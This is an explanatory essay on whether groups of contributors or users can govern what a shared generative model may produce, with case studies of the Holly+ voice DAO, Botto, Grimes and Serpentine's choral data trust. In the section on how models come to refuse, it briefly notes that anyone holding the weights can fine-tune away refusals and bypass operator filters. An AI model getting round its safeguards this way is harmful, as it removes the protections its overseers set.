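# Can stakeholder collectives govern what a shared generative model is permitted to do?

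## What it takes for a group to govern a generative model

A generative model is a trained program that produces text, images, sound or code on request. It is a shared model when many people use it or when many people's work went into it. A shared model needs use rules, which determine what it may produce and what its users may do with the results. For example, a use rule might determine whether the model may write campaign slogans or imitate a living singer. Companies set most use rules today, but some groups of contributors, users or affected people, called stakeholder collectives, have claimed a joint say in them.

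The real attempts fall into four kinds. Holders of blockchain tokens have voted on the uses of Holly+, a model of the musician Holly Herndon's voice. Members of the public have proposed and voted on principles for training a chatbot. Choirs and other contributors have tried to govern the datasets that hold their recordings. Foundations and developers have written licences for models and software, some of which forbid particular uses while others deliberately permit any use.

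Suppose that 300 translators form a cooperative and pool their past translations. They download a model that anyone may copy, train it further on the pool, and hire a hosting company to run the resulting model for members and paying clients. A year later, a client requests campaign leaflets in nine languages, and the members argue about whether their model may be used to write political advertising.

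### How a model comes to allow or refuse something

A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program's output resembles the examples it learns from, so the translators cannot delete a line that permits political advertising. The training data is therefore the earliest point at which anyone can intervene. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*, notes that a laboratory's choice of data or architecture (the layout of the network) may change how the finished model behaves. If the translators keep campaign material out of their pool, their model will probably write it a little less well, but it will still write it, since the model they downloaded had already learned from many slogans.

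Refusals mostly come from fine-tuning, a later round of training in which developers reinforce some answers and discourage others. People can judge the answers one by one, or developers can replace many of those judgements with a written list of principles. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses such a list and calls it a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticises and revises its own answers during training, using these principles.

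After a model is trained, its operator can place standing instructions ahead of every user's request. The operator is whoever runs the model and can change or switch off access to it. Instructions can conflict, so model developers train models to rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the ranking in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Each instruction has a level of authority. OpenAI's hard rules rank highest, and neither users nor developers who build products on the model can override them. Developers and users can override a larger set of defaults. Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build on its service and the users, and it may add its own guidelines on matters such as medical advice. If the translators had rented a commercial model, they would have been in the same position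 as those businesses. They could have forbidden political advertising in their own product, but they could not have lifted the company's hard rules or set rules for anyone else's product.

The operator also controls access and can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers now use safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

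The filters and standing instructions work only while requests pass through the operator's machines. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those filters and instructions, and can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. For this reason, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, counts the form of release, from a closed service through restricted copies to free download, as an act of governance, which the community around a model may or may not control. Once copies are out, the main tool left is the licence, the legal terms on which people may copy and use the model. People can ignore the licence, and it does not change what the model is able to do.

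Metagov's *Collective Governance for AI*, a guide to points where communities might intervene, presents the number of these points as encouraging. A group that could never build a large model may still manage a dataset, a round of tuning or a server. But whoever acts later in the sequence can often undo what a group achieved earlier, and Garrido-Merchán warns that collective control of one layer alone is fragile.

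### What collective governance is not

Metagov defines collective governance as a practice that makes "structures of power accountable to those affected by them", and its examples range from electing a board to holding a potluck. Determining who controls a use rule requires a narrower definition, such as Garrido-Merchán's, in which a defined community decides, under rules it gives itself, who has access to a shared resource, who contributes to it and who benefits. Collective governance in this sense differs from markets and regulation in who holds the right to decide, which belongs to the owners in a market and to the state under regulation.

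A statute against machine-written political advertising would bind the translators however they had voted. Legal and collective control can still work together, since a law could require operators to obey a collective. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) presents collective control as the technical counterpart of regulation, operating within the many decisions developers make when they build a system.

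*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes individual opt-out from collective governance, which are easy to confuse because both start from contributors' rights. Consent determines whether a person's work enters training, while model governance determines who may then use, adapt, pass on or withdraw the resulting model. A translator who removes her files before training gains no say over what the model learns to do from everyone else's. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes a design that would make leaving more effective. Each contributor supplies a separate model and can attach conditions or leave, and the others can reassemble the system without them. The researchers say they have not implemented collective governance, and they leave the procedure for deciding permitted uses to future work.

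Personal settings reach less far still. A user who tells a chatbot never to write campaign copy has changed that user's own conversations and nobody else's. Shareholders do make decisions that bind everyone who uses a company's model, but their votes follow from ownership, and they need not have contributed to the model or ever have used it. (Governance tokens, blockchain units that usually carry one vote each, blur this line, because people can often buy them.)

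Open release is a harder case because it disperses power without giving the group joint control. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* describes open-source AI as the more democratic form of the technology because it disperses power among the people. But if all 300 translators take home a copy of the weights, each can decide whether to allow political advertising only on their own copy.

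### Which decisions suit a vote

A collective would be unwise to vote on every decision about a model, even if it could. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of what blockchain technology and AI can do for each other, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) sort the decisions in training a model by how well they suit community control. In their view, values suit it best, because which values a model should follow is a normative question, and answering it means combining the views of people who differ. Low-level architecture suits it worst, because matters such as the number of layers in a network are technical. Data falls between the two. Selecting training data involves trade-offs between values, but the initial training of a large model uses so much material that nobody could collect meaningful opinions on it, so they would direct community input towards fine-tuning. Evaluation is also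 mixed, since a community can have views on how safe a model must be before release, but choosing and interpreting the tests takes expertise.

Bachmann and colleagues are more willing to let the public influence a model's architecture. They grant that the details are too specialised for the public to decide directly, but the choice affects how explainable and accessible a system is and how much energy it uses, and people have preferences about those things. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the translators could sensibly vote that their model must run on an ordinary laptop and leave the design of its layers to an engineer.

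Projects have so far stayed close to the cautious view. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports on projects in several fields where users helped define the problem and design the interface, while researchers chose the architecture and training procedure. In an education project, however, students' annotations directly shaped how the model specialised. These cases show where researchers invited people to take part, but are only weak evidence of where people could have contributed, since the farmers in the agricultural project had no part in the technical decisions.

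The translators disagree about a use. Bachmann and colleagues place this kind of question at the very start of development: should anyone build or deploy a system for this purpose? The question is about values, so it is a good candidate for a vote, but it is less clear that the translators alone should decide it. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes that public participation should grow with risk. It lists automated political advertising among the deployments that need mandatory review by a committee of varied stakeholders with the power to shut a system down.

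### Five conditions for control

To control a use rule, a collective needs a known membership, a procedure that yields a rule, authority over the operator, a way to translate the rule into the model's conduct, and enforcement. Some of these conditions predate generative AI. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations, and drew from them eight design principles, which Garrido-Merchán applies to AI. They include clear boundaries around the resource and the community, a say in the rules for most of those affected, monitors who answer to the members, and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. In the fisheries Ostrom studied, the people who made the rules also did the fishing. With a generative model, the people who vote are separate from both the company that runs the model and the model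 that produces the output, so a decision can fail to pass from one to the next. This is why the collective also needs authority over the operator and a way to translate the rule into the model's conduct.

Membership fails if nobody can say who the 300 are. The pool might contain work by translators who never joined, or anyone with an e-mail address might be able to register, allowing a campaign consultant to register forty times. Allen and colleagues note that public blockchains, which anyone may join, are vulnerable to this kind of repeat registration, called a Sybil attack, and that the defences remain imperfect.

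A group that knows who its members are may still be unable to agree on a rule. Suppose the translators have three options: ban political advertising, allow it with a label, or allow it freely. A hundred members prefer the ban, then the label, then free use. Another hundred prefer the label, then free use, then the ban. The last hundred prefer free use, but would take a ban over a label that ties the cooperative's name to party propaganda. So 200 members prefer the ban to the label, 200 prefer the label to free use, and 200 prefer free use to the ban. Whichever option the cooperative adopts, two thirds of its members would rather have another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests the Borda rule as one way to combine rankings, but it produces a tie here. With two points for a first place and one for a second, each option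 scores 300. The cooperative then needs a tie-break or a chair who sets the order of votes, and in a case like this, either one decides the outcome.

Authority over the operator is the condition that a well-run vote most easily hides. Bachmann and colleagues write a deployed system as a function f, which takes a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders and returns an output Y:

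f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

If f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X) whatever the members prefer, they have no influence, however fair their ballot. Such a system still passes the standard test of anonymity, which requires a voting method to treat all voters alike, because it ignores every voter. The formal model leaves the company in control off the list of stakeholders because the company decides what f is. So the translators need power over the choice of f, which they don't get by having their preferences included as inputs. A contract that requires the hosting company to "consider" their resolutions only makes those preferences inputs. The translators need binding authority, the power to make a decision that the operator must follow. They might get it from a right to dismiss the host and move the model elsewhere. They might also become the operator. Schneider's *An inference cooperative for academic AI* recommends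 this route to universities, through a cooperative that runs AI services itself under a board that its members elect.

Even if the host is willing, someone must still turn "no political advertising" into training examples, standing instructions or a filter, and decide whether the rule covers a charity's appeal before a referendum, or a party manifesto that a newspaper wants in Polish. The model may not follow even a precise rule. OpenAI gives four reasons why its own models do not fully follow the Model Spec: training lags behind changes to the text, it can accidentally teach contrary behaviour, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn something different from its examples than the developers intended. If a company with full control of its models has this problem, a cooperative should expect it too. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a useful check, which is to compare the output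 that takes account of people's preferences with the output that ignores them. If the translators' model now refuses to translate election news, and the members preferred how it behaved before, then their rule has been implemented badly, even though the vote was sound.

Enforcement deals with people who get around the rule. A client can request the leaflet one innocent sentence at a time. The host, which earns a fee on each job, can neglect to check the requests. A member who kept a copy of the weights can run the model at home without any instructions. The cooperative needs someone who reads the records and answers to the members, and penalties it can impose on the client and the host. It can do little about the copy at home beyond expelling the member and suing. Some blockchain communities avoid part of the problem because their votes change the governed code directly. Allen and colleagues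 point out that votes can't do this for a model that runs outside the blockchain, and that the methods for proving that a developer trained a model as the community decided are still far from usable on the most advanced systems.

### Control without a right to it

All five conditions concern power, and a group can meet all of them without having any right to decide. For example, the twelve translators who understand servers could hold the passwords and the only copy of the weights. They know who they are, vote among themselves, run the machine, and can tune the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. They would have complete control, but the other 288 members, whose work the model was trained on, would have good reason to object.

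The twelve lack legitimacy, which gives people, including those who lost the vote, good reason to accept a decision. The full cooperative has a better claim to it, but a limited one, because the leaflets would go to voters who don't belong to any translators' cooperative. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public. They want a democratic process to decide how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, but someone would have to choose that council. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge the same gap in their own proposal, which has no clear method for identifying who may legitimately speak for a community.

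## Who gets a vote: the Holly+ voice model and other likeness models

Suppose the translators' pool contains work by 40 people who never joined the cooperative, and they now ask for the right to vote. The 300 members vote 160 to 140 against admitting them. If the 40 had been able to vote and had supported their own admission, it would have passed 180 to 160. Another vote could not settle which count is right, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

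Deciding who belongs to a stakeholder collective is a case of what political theorists call the democratic boundary problem. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the theorist F. G. Whelan, who thought the problem showed a limit of democracy itself. Voting is how a group decides things, so the group has to exist before anyone can vote. For states, existing borders and citizenship mostly settle who belongs. A generative model has neither, so whoever sets up a collective around it has to pick the first voters.

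In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller argues that theorists have focused too narrowly on who may vote. He thinks that question should be answered together with the questions of whom the decisions apply to and which issues the group may decide. A club that should not tell strangers how to use a model might still be the right body to decide which works carry the club's name.

### Four possible electorates

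Deciding who gets a vote is hardest for a likeness model, which imitates one identifiable person's voice, face or style. A political party might want to use a model of a living singer's voice for a campaign song. The singer has an obvious claim to decide, since listeners may think the song expresses her own opinion, but if she decides alone there is no collective. The people who contributed to the model, including the musicians on the recordings and the engineers who trained it, also have a claim. Users know what the model can do and would have to work under the rule, though many of them would gain from a lax one. The song also affects people outside these groups, such as the rival candidate it mocks or the session singer who would otherwise have had the job.

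Sometimes one person belongs to several of these groups. The first Holly+ model was trained only on Holly Herndon's voice. In *Holly+*, a 2022 Ars Electronica interview, Herndon recalls that once the tools could produce a naturalistic likeness, she and her partner Mat Dryhurst felt comfortable training only on themselves. That choice removed most of the possible conflict between the person imitated and the people who contributed data.

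The case for the widest electorate rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that democracy requires giving a say to all those affected by a decision, and only to them (Valentini, *Who Should Decide?*). *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea back at least to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". The principle explains why people often feel that something is wrong when a company or a club makes a rule that harms outsiders.

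But nobody can tell whom a decision affects before knowing what the decision is. Banning campaign songs affects the parties that wanted them, while allowing them affects the people who hear them. The organisers would therefore have to invite everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since someone also chooses which options go on the ballot, they would have to consider every possible ballot too, which for a free online tool means inviting more or less everyone. The political theorist Robert Goodin accepts this expansive reading. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his reading is the only coherent one, but that it leaves the principle unable to determine who gets a vote, which is what theorists wanted it for.

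Valentini lists two rival principles. The all-subjected principle gives a say to those subject to the decision, which for a voice model would mean mainly its users and would leave out the mocked candidate. The affinity principle, which trails the other two in the debate, gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. Another option is to keep the wide electorate but give more votes to people who stand to lose more. Someone would then have to measure each person's potential loss, but the singer would at least have more votes than a casual listener.

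### How Herndon chose the voters

Holly+ opened in July 2021. Never Before Heard Sounds, a company that makes musical instruments with machine learning, had trained the model on several hours of Herndon's isolated vocal recordings. Visitors to the website could upload up to five minutes of audio and get back the same pitches and rhythms in a processed version of her voice. According to VICE's *Holly Herndon Deepfaked Herself Into a ‘Digital Twin’ That Sings Any Song*, Herndon reported 18.5 requests a second soon after the launch and a thousand converted songs within an hour.

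In *Holly+*, the post that announced the project, Herndon planned to share control of this "digital twin" with a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that votes and holds funds through programs on a blockchain. Members would vote with governance tokens called VOICE. Herndon would give these to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists she had selected to make new work with the voice, with no public sale. She told VICE that the people voting on official uses had to understand "who I am and what I represent".

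An artist who had made a song with the voice could submit it to the DAO, and the token holders would vote on whether it was an appropriate or inspiring use. If they approved, the DAO would issue an NFT, a blockchain record that certifies ownership of a digital work, and auction it. The artist would get 50 per cent of the proceeds, the DAO 40 per cent and Herndon 10 per cent, which she called rent. The Holly+ auction site set a 10 per cent royalty on resales and divided it in the same proportions, so the artist would get 5 per cent of the resale price.

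Herndon expected the token holders to choose well because the value of their tokens would depend on the reputation of her voice, giving them a reason to turn down bad art and ugly associations. How well this works depends on where the 40 per cent goes, and the sources differ. It goes to the members according to one passage of Herndon's post, VICE and a 2023 profile of Herndon in TIME. The roadmap at the end of the post returns it to the DAO instead. The auction site says it goes to the treasury, as does Dryhurst in an interview with Yalcinkaya (2021), *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+*. The roadmap suggests one way to reconcile these accounts. It puts the money into the DAO in 2021 and plans a company for 2022 that would share profits with members, so the treasury may have been paid first and the members later, if at all.

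If members keep the money, they have a reason to approve whatever sells. Cotton and Tatar (2023) argue in *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* that controversy sells and that people who profit from a voice may not distinguish what is acceptable from what is profitable. A treasury that pays only for new tools would weaken this incentive but not remove it, since a scandal might also raise the price of the tokens.

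Herndon wanted the DAO to take over the rights to the voice model when she died, because she had seen families inherit music catalogues and exploit them for short-term gains. Until then, she keeps those rights herself, according to Water & Music's *Music DAO Deep Dives, Pt. 10*. Almost two years after the launch, she told the interviewer Luz Maria Orozco that she could also veto any use of her voice, a power she "may never use". The members therefore cannot overrule her while she is alive. This resembles an extreme form of weighting votes by what people stand to lose, in which one person's vote outweighs all the others.

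### What the members could decide

The DAO's main power was to choose which songs to certify as official and sell. Its members were also to vote on how to spend the treasury and, eventually, on commercial licences. They had no say over what the public did with the tool. Herndon told users that they could use the results as they saw fit, and the Holly+ auction site assured artists that submitted songs remained theirs to release on albums or streaming services. If members had rejected a political party's campaign song made with Holly+, the party could still have used it.

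The rules on commercial use are less clear. VICE reported that nobody could use the songs commercially without permission, and a passage in Herndon's own post reserves the profits from such works for the model's owners and stewards. But the auction site encouraged artists to put their songs on streaming services, which is hard to reconcile with those restrictions. The law on imitating voices might let Herndon sue over some unofficial uses, but that right would be hers and would not come from the DAO's vote.

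Dryhurst defended the arrangement by saying that the label clears up confusion. He told Yalcinkaya that someone who hears Holly+ "saying something strange" can check whether the DAO approved the recording or whether it is a bootleg. Falling Walls' profile of the project, *Holly Herndon*, likewise argues that Herndon can easily disown an offensive piece unless the stewards approved it. So the members governed attribution, and only for listeners who checked. Herndon seems to have wanted it this way. In *Holly Herndon for One for All* (Sosnovskaya, 2021), she says that by releasing the tool she has "zero control over the context" in which people use her voice, and calls that exciting.

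Cotton and Tatar conclude that the DAO did not substantially decentralise decisions. They argue that Herndon and Never Before Heard Sounds had already settled how the model worked, how people could use it and what the stewards could vote on, and that the stewards had no control over how the model developed afterwards. This goes a little too far, because Herndon's post promised members a vote on new tools, and the auction site promised them a vote on funding those tools. Still, a decision from 2022 supports the criticism. The team was working on a second, more realistic voice, which would be easier to misuse, and Herndon told Ars Electronica that "we are creating guard rails for the usage". By "we" she meant the people building the instrument, and she mentioned no vote. A limit on what users may do with a realistic copy of someone's voice is a use rule in the full sense, and one would expect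 a DAO of this kind to decide it.

### What became of the DAO

Eight months after the launch, Dryhurst told Water & Music that the DAO was still closed to outsiders. Its members voted by adding emoji to Discord messages, and only on what he called "small things such as how to structure the first NFT sale". A company existed on paper, but the project had not yet adopted the blockchain voting system it had announced. The project was short of money. The first sale had raised 15 ether, which barely paid for creating the tokens and for a part-time administrator, and a second item, the raw singing model, had not reached its reserve price of 15 ether. Voting on the Ethereum blockchain was also expensive. Dryhurst presented the slow pace as a choice to avoid risks that he and Herndon did not want to take with her voice.

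Songs did go through the process. Ars Electronica's *STARTS Prize of the EU Commission for Holly Herndon* (2022), which announced a 20,000-euro award, reports that the DAO had hundreds of members and had sold 70 works. A year later, TIME counted 71 official songs, most of them sold. The counts do not quite agree, but they suggest that the members certified nearly all the songs in the first year and very few afterward. TIME also describes the members as rejecting offensive or tasteless songs. Neither account gives a tally, names a rejected song or mentions a vote on a commercial licence, and Cotton and Tatar could not find out who the stewards were. No record has come to light of a substantive vote since 2023.

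Herndon told Orozco that she was "really happy with the first experiment", and that it would have been too expensive to try without the DAO's automatic contracts and revenue splits. About a year earlier, Dryhurst had named the cost of the same technology as one of the project's problems. Herndon also mentioned that she had never met many of the members, which is hard to reconcile with the reason she had given for choosing them by hand.

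Since then, the couple has largely stopped mentioning the DAO when discussing the project. In an interview with Chiou (2025) in *IN CONVERSATION WITH*, Dryhurst describes Holly+ as an attempt to place one's identity in the public domain by default, and says he is less idealistic about DAOs than he was. When Chiou asks him what has worked, he names Bitcoin, Ethereum and some groups of NFT collectors, but not the Holly+ DAO. In Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*, Herndon speaks of Holly+ in the past tense and does not mention its governance. These interviews are about other work, including the couple's later projects with choirs such as The Call, so the omission is weak evidence. But if DAO members were still actively making decisions, Herndon or Dryhurst would probably have mentioned it.

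### Botto and Grimes

Botto, an image generator presented as an autonomous artist, shows that a DAO built around a generative model can last. Its token holders vote on which pictures to auction, and their votes also steer the pictures it makes next. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, reports that the project has made millions from its art, at a time when many investors and founders have given up on DAOs. When Chiou asked Dryhurst about Botto, he called it one of the few enduring examples.

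Botto decides membership by selling votes. Anyone can buy its tokens, and those who hold more have more say, as in most DAOs. A few large holders could therefore take control, but this risk is less serious for Botto than it would have been for Holly+, because Botto imitates nobody. A stranger who bought a thousand votes in Botto would influence some pictures, whereas in an open Holly+ DAO they would have influenced what counts as Herndon's voice. Botto's members also have an easier job because the public does not operate the system. They choose among its pictures and never have to decide what other people may do with it.

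Unlike Herndon, the musician Grimes held no vote. In April 2023 she invited anyone to make songs with an AI version of her voice, asked for half the royalties on any successful song, and kept the option of having songs with especially toxic lyrics taken down. Under both schemes, the person who makes a song keeps half. Grimes takes the other half and makes the decisions herself, while Herndon takes 10% and leaves 40% to a collective that helps her decide.

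While both women are alive, the two schemes are more alike than they seem, because each woman can refuse to endorse a song whatever anyone else thinks. In return for the 40 per cent, Herndon gets some help sorting songs, a fund for new tools, and a body that could take over after she dies. A personal licence like Grimes's leaves later decisions to whoever inherits the rights, which Herndon wanted to avoid.

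### Voting by invitation

There is a good case for letting Herndon choose the voters. The DAO was deciding what counted as her, and an open sale would have let anyone with money take part. Dryhurst told Water & Music that they did not want a chat full of "wen moon" types, crypto slang for people who only ask when the price will go up. Hand-picking members also prevents one person from registering many times, which an open list makes easy. Dryhurst acknowledges that this excludes people. In a discussion of art institutions, he told Chiou that gatekeeping is necessary and that the remedy is to have more gates.

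Cotton and Tatar object that the entry procedure is "highly selective, curatorial", and that it favours people with money, connections and a familiarity with crypto. Herndon's view of voices strengthens the objection. She holds that a voice is partly communal, because people learn to speak and sing by copying others, and she asked in the interview with Orozco why the governance of her public persona should not be more public too. By that reasoning, the East Tennessee church choirs she sang in before she turned to electronic music have some claim to a vote, as do the listeners who made her persona public. The actual voters are a much narrower group of collectors, friends and selected artists.

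How much this matters depends on what the voters can do, as Miller's approach would suggest. An artist whom the Holly+ DAO turns down loses a certificate and a chance at an auction, but can still release the song immediately. Choosing members by invitation protects Herndon but excludes others, which seems acceptable mainly because the DAO has had so little power over them. It would be much harder to defend if the members could license the voice to a political party or shut the tool down for everybody.

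The protection may not outlast Herndon, either. It depends on her judging who understands her work, and the DAO is supposed to take over when she no longer can. Cotton and Tatar ask how stewards a hundred years from now could honour her wishes when nobody alive remembers her. The stewards also might not be people she chose. VOICE tokens follow a common Ethereum standard, ERC-20, under which holders can normally transfer their tokens, so unless the DAO restricts transfers, a trusted friend's vote could end up with a stranger or the friend's heirs. The question of who should get a vote would then reopen, without Herndon there to settle it.

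The translators could borrow the part of Herndon's arrangement that works and let the 300 members decide which translations go out under the cooperative's name. The 40 outsiders would have little ground for complaint about that. They would have a stronger objection if the members alone decided whether the model may write campaign leaflets, because it was also trained on the outsiders' work without anyone asking them.

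## Consent to training and control of the trained model

Suppose the cooperative had asked the 40 outsiders before training, and all of them had agreed. Nobody could complain that it took their work, but the 40 would have no more say over the campaign leaflets than before. They agreed only to the training, and the resulting model may run for years under rules that the 300 members can change at any meeting.

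Contributors can still gain influence over how a model is used by attaching conditions to their permission to train. The 40 might agree only if the cooperative promises in writing that the model will never write political advertising. They would then have used their power to withhold their files, which they certainly have, to obtain a rule on use. Several groups of contributors have tried something similar, with mixed success.

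### Storage, circulation and learning

Perry and colleagues describe three layers at which a creative community can control its work. Storage covers where the files are kept and who can access them. Circulation covers the terms on which the files move, including credit, licensing, payment and the right to withdraw. Learning covers who may train a model, on which data and hardware, and who then holds, adapts and governs the result. Perry and colleagues studied artists' trusts, cooperatives and consent schemes, and found that contributors had real control over storage and circulation but could do little more at the learning layer than agree to training or refuse it.

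Keeping people's data in private storage doesn't give them ownership of the model trained on it. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning, in which each phone calculates how the model should change based on what its owner has typed. The phone sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes from many phones into one model. The typing never leaves the phone, but Google owns the model.

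A lone artist can control all three layers. Anna Ridler photographed and labelled ten thousand tulips, exhibited the dataset as a work in its own right, and trained an image model on it herself. It is harder for several people to control a model jointly because, as Perry and colleagues point out, artists have few ways to share one with their peers on terms they set. Existing tools help only a little. Fairly Trained certifies that a model's developer had licences for the training data, which covers only how the model was trained. Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used family of free licences, has proposed signals with which creators can ask developers to release openly any model trained on their work. These signals do address the trained model, but they bind only developers who choose to honour them.

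Perry and colleagues chose their examples to make an argument rather than to survey the field, so their finding is a pattern across some well-known arts projects. One of their main examples, a choral singing dataset, also fits the pattern less neatly than they suggest.

### Fifteen choirs and a data steward

In March 2024 Serpentine, a public gallery in London, called on artists and institutions to become stewards of data, as Jebb reported in *London's Serpentine Galleries calls for artists and institutions to become 'stewards'* (2024). It tried out the idea in a project with Herndon and Dryhurst, who wrote a songbook for training a model and travelled across the UK to record 15 community choirs singing it. At each session eight soloists had their own microphones, and other microphones recorded the whole choir. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Data Card* lists 483 recordings, totalling about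 240 gigabytes. IRCAM, a French music research institute, built choral models from them with help from Stability AI, and visitors could hear the models in *The Call*, an exhibition that ran from October 2024 to February 2025.

Serpentine's exhibition page, *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, describes a "Data Trust experiment" that would distribute power between the singers and the people who use the models. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the experiment in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*. They are well informed but not neutral, since Jennifer Ding was the project's data steward and Eva Jäger curated the exhibition.

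The experiment tested a trusted data intermediary, a body that holds and exercises contributors' rights in a dataset on their behalf. Its members were Serpentine curators, legal experts and Ding, who was the choirs' main contact. Ding held video calls, open to every singer, to explain how developers would train the models and to ask where in the process the singers wanted more information or influence. The team then ran a survey and an online vote.

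In the survey, only 4 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst creating a model for the exhibition, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one on the same recordings. More than a fifth were therefore uncomfortable with outsiders but not with the artists. An ordinary opt-out cannot record that view, because it covers only whether the recordings may be used for training. Ding and colleagues conclude that who uses the data, and for what, may matter more to people than sharing it.

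They also take the low figure for the artists as a sign that openness about data reduces distrust. That is less certain, because these choirs had accepted an invitation to sing for Herndon and Dryhurst, and any choir that disliked the idea had presumably declined. The number of respondents is also unclear. The paper reports over 100 responses "from each of the 15 choirs", which would total more than 1,500, but elsewhere it puts the singers only in the hundreds. More likely, the team received a little over 100 responses in all, from singers in every choir, in which case the 4 per cent were about four people and the 25 per cent about 25.

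Two other results support treating the singers as groups. Over 92 per cent were interested in credit for their choir, compared with 34 per cent for themselves. Many also disliked hearing their singing called "data", which some found "dehumanising", though others found the idea exciting.

### From the vote to a licence

The team held the vote on Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote on short statements. The vote started with 20 statements about who might use the recordings and the model, and how. Only 37 singers took part, but they cast over 700 votes, about 19 each on average, so most of them must have voted on nearly the whole list.

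The 37 voters fell into three opinion groups. One was relaxed about sharing and reuse, while the other two were more cautious and opposed public sharing and commercial use. Even so, 90 per cent of voters agreed that Serpentine should share the dataset with users who comply with the licence terms. This is weaker support than it sounds, since people can agree to it while disagreeing about what the licence should say. The responses on specific terms are more informative. Around 80 per cent of voters, or about 30 people, were interested in sharing for non-commercial uses, provided that users credit the choirs and share their own results under the same terms. Ding and colleagues concluded that a standard Creative Commons licence with those conditions, CC BY-NC-SA, would suit the dataset.

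The team's lawyers then designed three legal instruments. The first made a Serpentine company the trusted data intermediary, so that a legal person could sign contracts, license the recordings to others and enforce the terms. The second was a Performance Rights Agreement between that company and the singers. It pooled the singers' individual rights over recordings of their performances so that the company could set terms on who may use the dataset, for what purposes, and with what credit and payment. The third, a Data Rights Mandate, let soloists, whose voices a listener might recognise, authorise the company to exercise their rights under UK data protection law. With eight soloists in each choir, the mandate could cover about 120 people.

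Pooling solves a practical problem, because an amateur singer is unlikely to negotiate with an AI company or take one to court alone. But as Ding and colleagues describe them, none of the three instruments lets the choirs vote on later requests or dismiss the intermediary. In a legal trust, trustees must manage property for the beneficiaries, who can sue them if they fail to. The choirs instead had contracts with a gallery's company, so the quotation marks in the title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) seem apt. *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, a summary by Future Art Ecosystems, the Serpentine initiative that incubated the experiment, reports challenges with participatory decision-making and the law.

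### How far the choral licence reaches

The licence that Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) drew up for the recordings does cover models trained on them. Licensees may use both the recordings and the models only for their own non-commercial art, education, research or private purposes. If they publish or distribute such a model, they must do so under CC BY-NC-SA, so the ban on commercial use also binds anyone who receives it. They must also follow a code of conduct that Serpentine developed, although the licence text has a placeholder where the address of the code should be.

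Serpentine was stricter about the recordings themselves than Ding and colleagues had suggested. CC BY-NC-SA would have let anyone pass the recordings on. The final licence forbids this, which suits the two groups of voters who opposed public sharing.

The claim that contributor governance stops at the learning layer therefore needs some qualification. Perry and colleagues are right that the choirs do not decide who may adapt the model or on what terms it circulates, but a later model does come with terms that largely match what the singers said they wanted. The singers have no power to apply or change those terms. A company that wants to sell a choral model must write to Serpentine, which may grant or refuse permission, and the licence does not oblige Serpentine to ask the choirs.

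The terms may also bind less than they seem to. Under one clause, the licence does not limit any use of a model that would be lawful without permission. If the law lets people run a model without the consent of the singers whose recordings trained it, the non-commercial rule may have little effect on the model. When a licence ends, the licensee must delete all copies of the recordings but has no express duty to delete the models.

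The order of events also put the singers at a disadvantage. Two months after the exhibition opened in October 2024, Ding and colleagues still described the release terms for the dataset and the models as a matter for future negotiation with the developers. By then the models existed, and the singers had already handed over their recordings, so they could no longer withhold them.

Little seems to have happened to the dataset since. A May 2025 copy of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists a compressed preview as available to people who share their contact details, and the two complete versions as unavailable. It shows 21 downloads in the previous month. There is no record of a public release of the exhibition's models. The licence's rules for later models may therefore never have been applied to a difficult case, such as an advertising agency that wants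 to generate choral music.

Herndon and Dryhurst followed with a German sequel, *Starmirror*, at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin. Choirs and visitors sang in the exhibition hall, and KW Institute for Contemporary Art (2025) announced that the recordings would form a public dataset and train an AI choir to debut in Düsseldorf. In *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia* (Bauman, 2025), Dryhurst described the consent procedure, saying that anyone uneasy about the recording should simply not sing. Visitors who know this rule beforehand have a clear way to refuse, but the procedure gives those who do sing no say over what the finished model performs.

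### Artworks, code and speech

Unlike the choirs, the members of the TRANSFER Data Trust have a regular vote. TRANSFER is a cooperative that began when a gallery dissolved in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive and links it with the others, so losing one copy does not destroy the work. According to Perry and colleagues, the members share a commission on sales every year and vote every quarter on who looks after the common archive and on what terms. Without this vote, unpaid maintenance falls to whoever can afford to do it. Members can also withdraw their work from the archive, but not from a model already trained on it.

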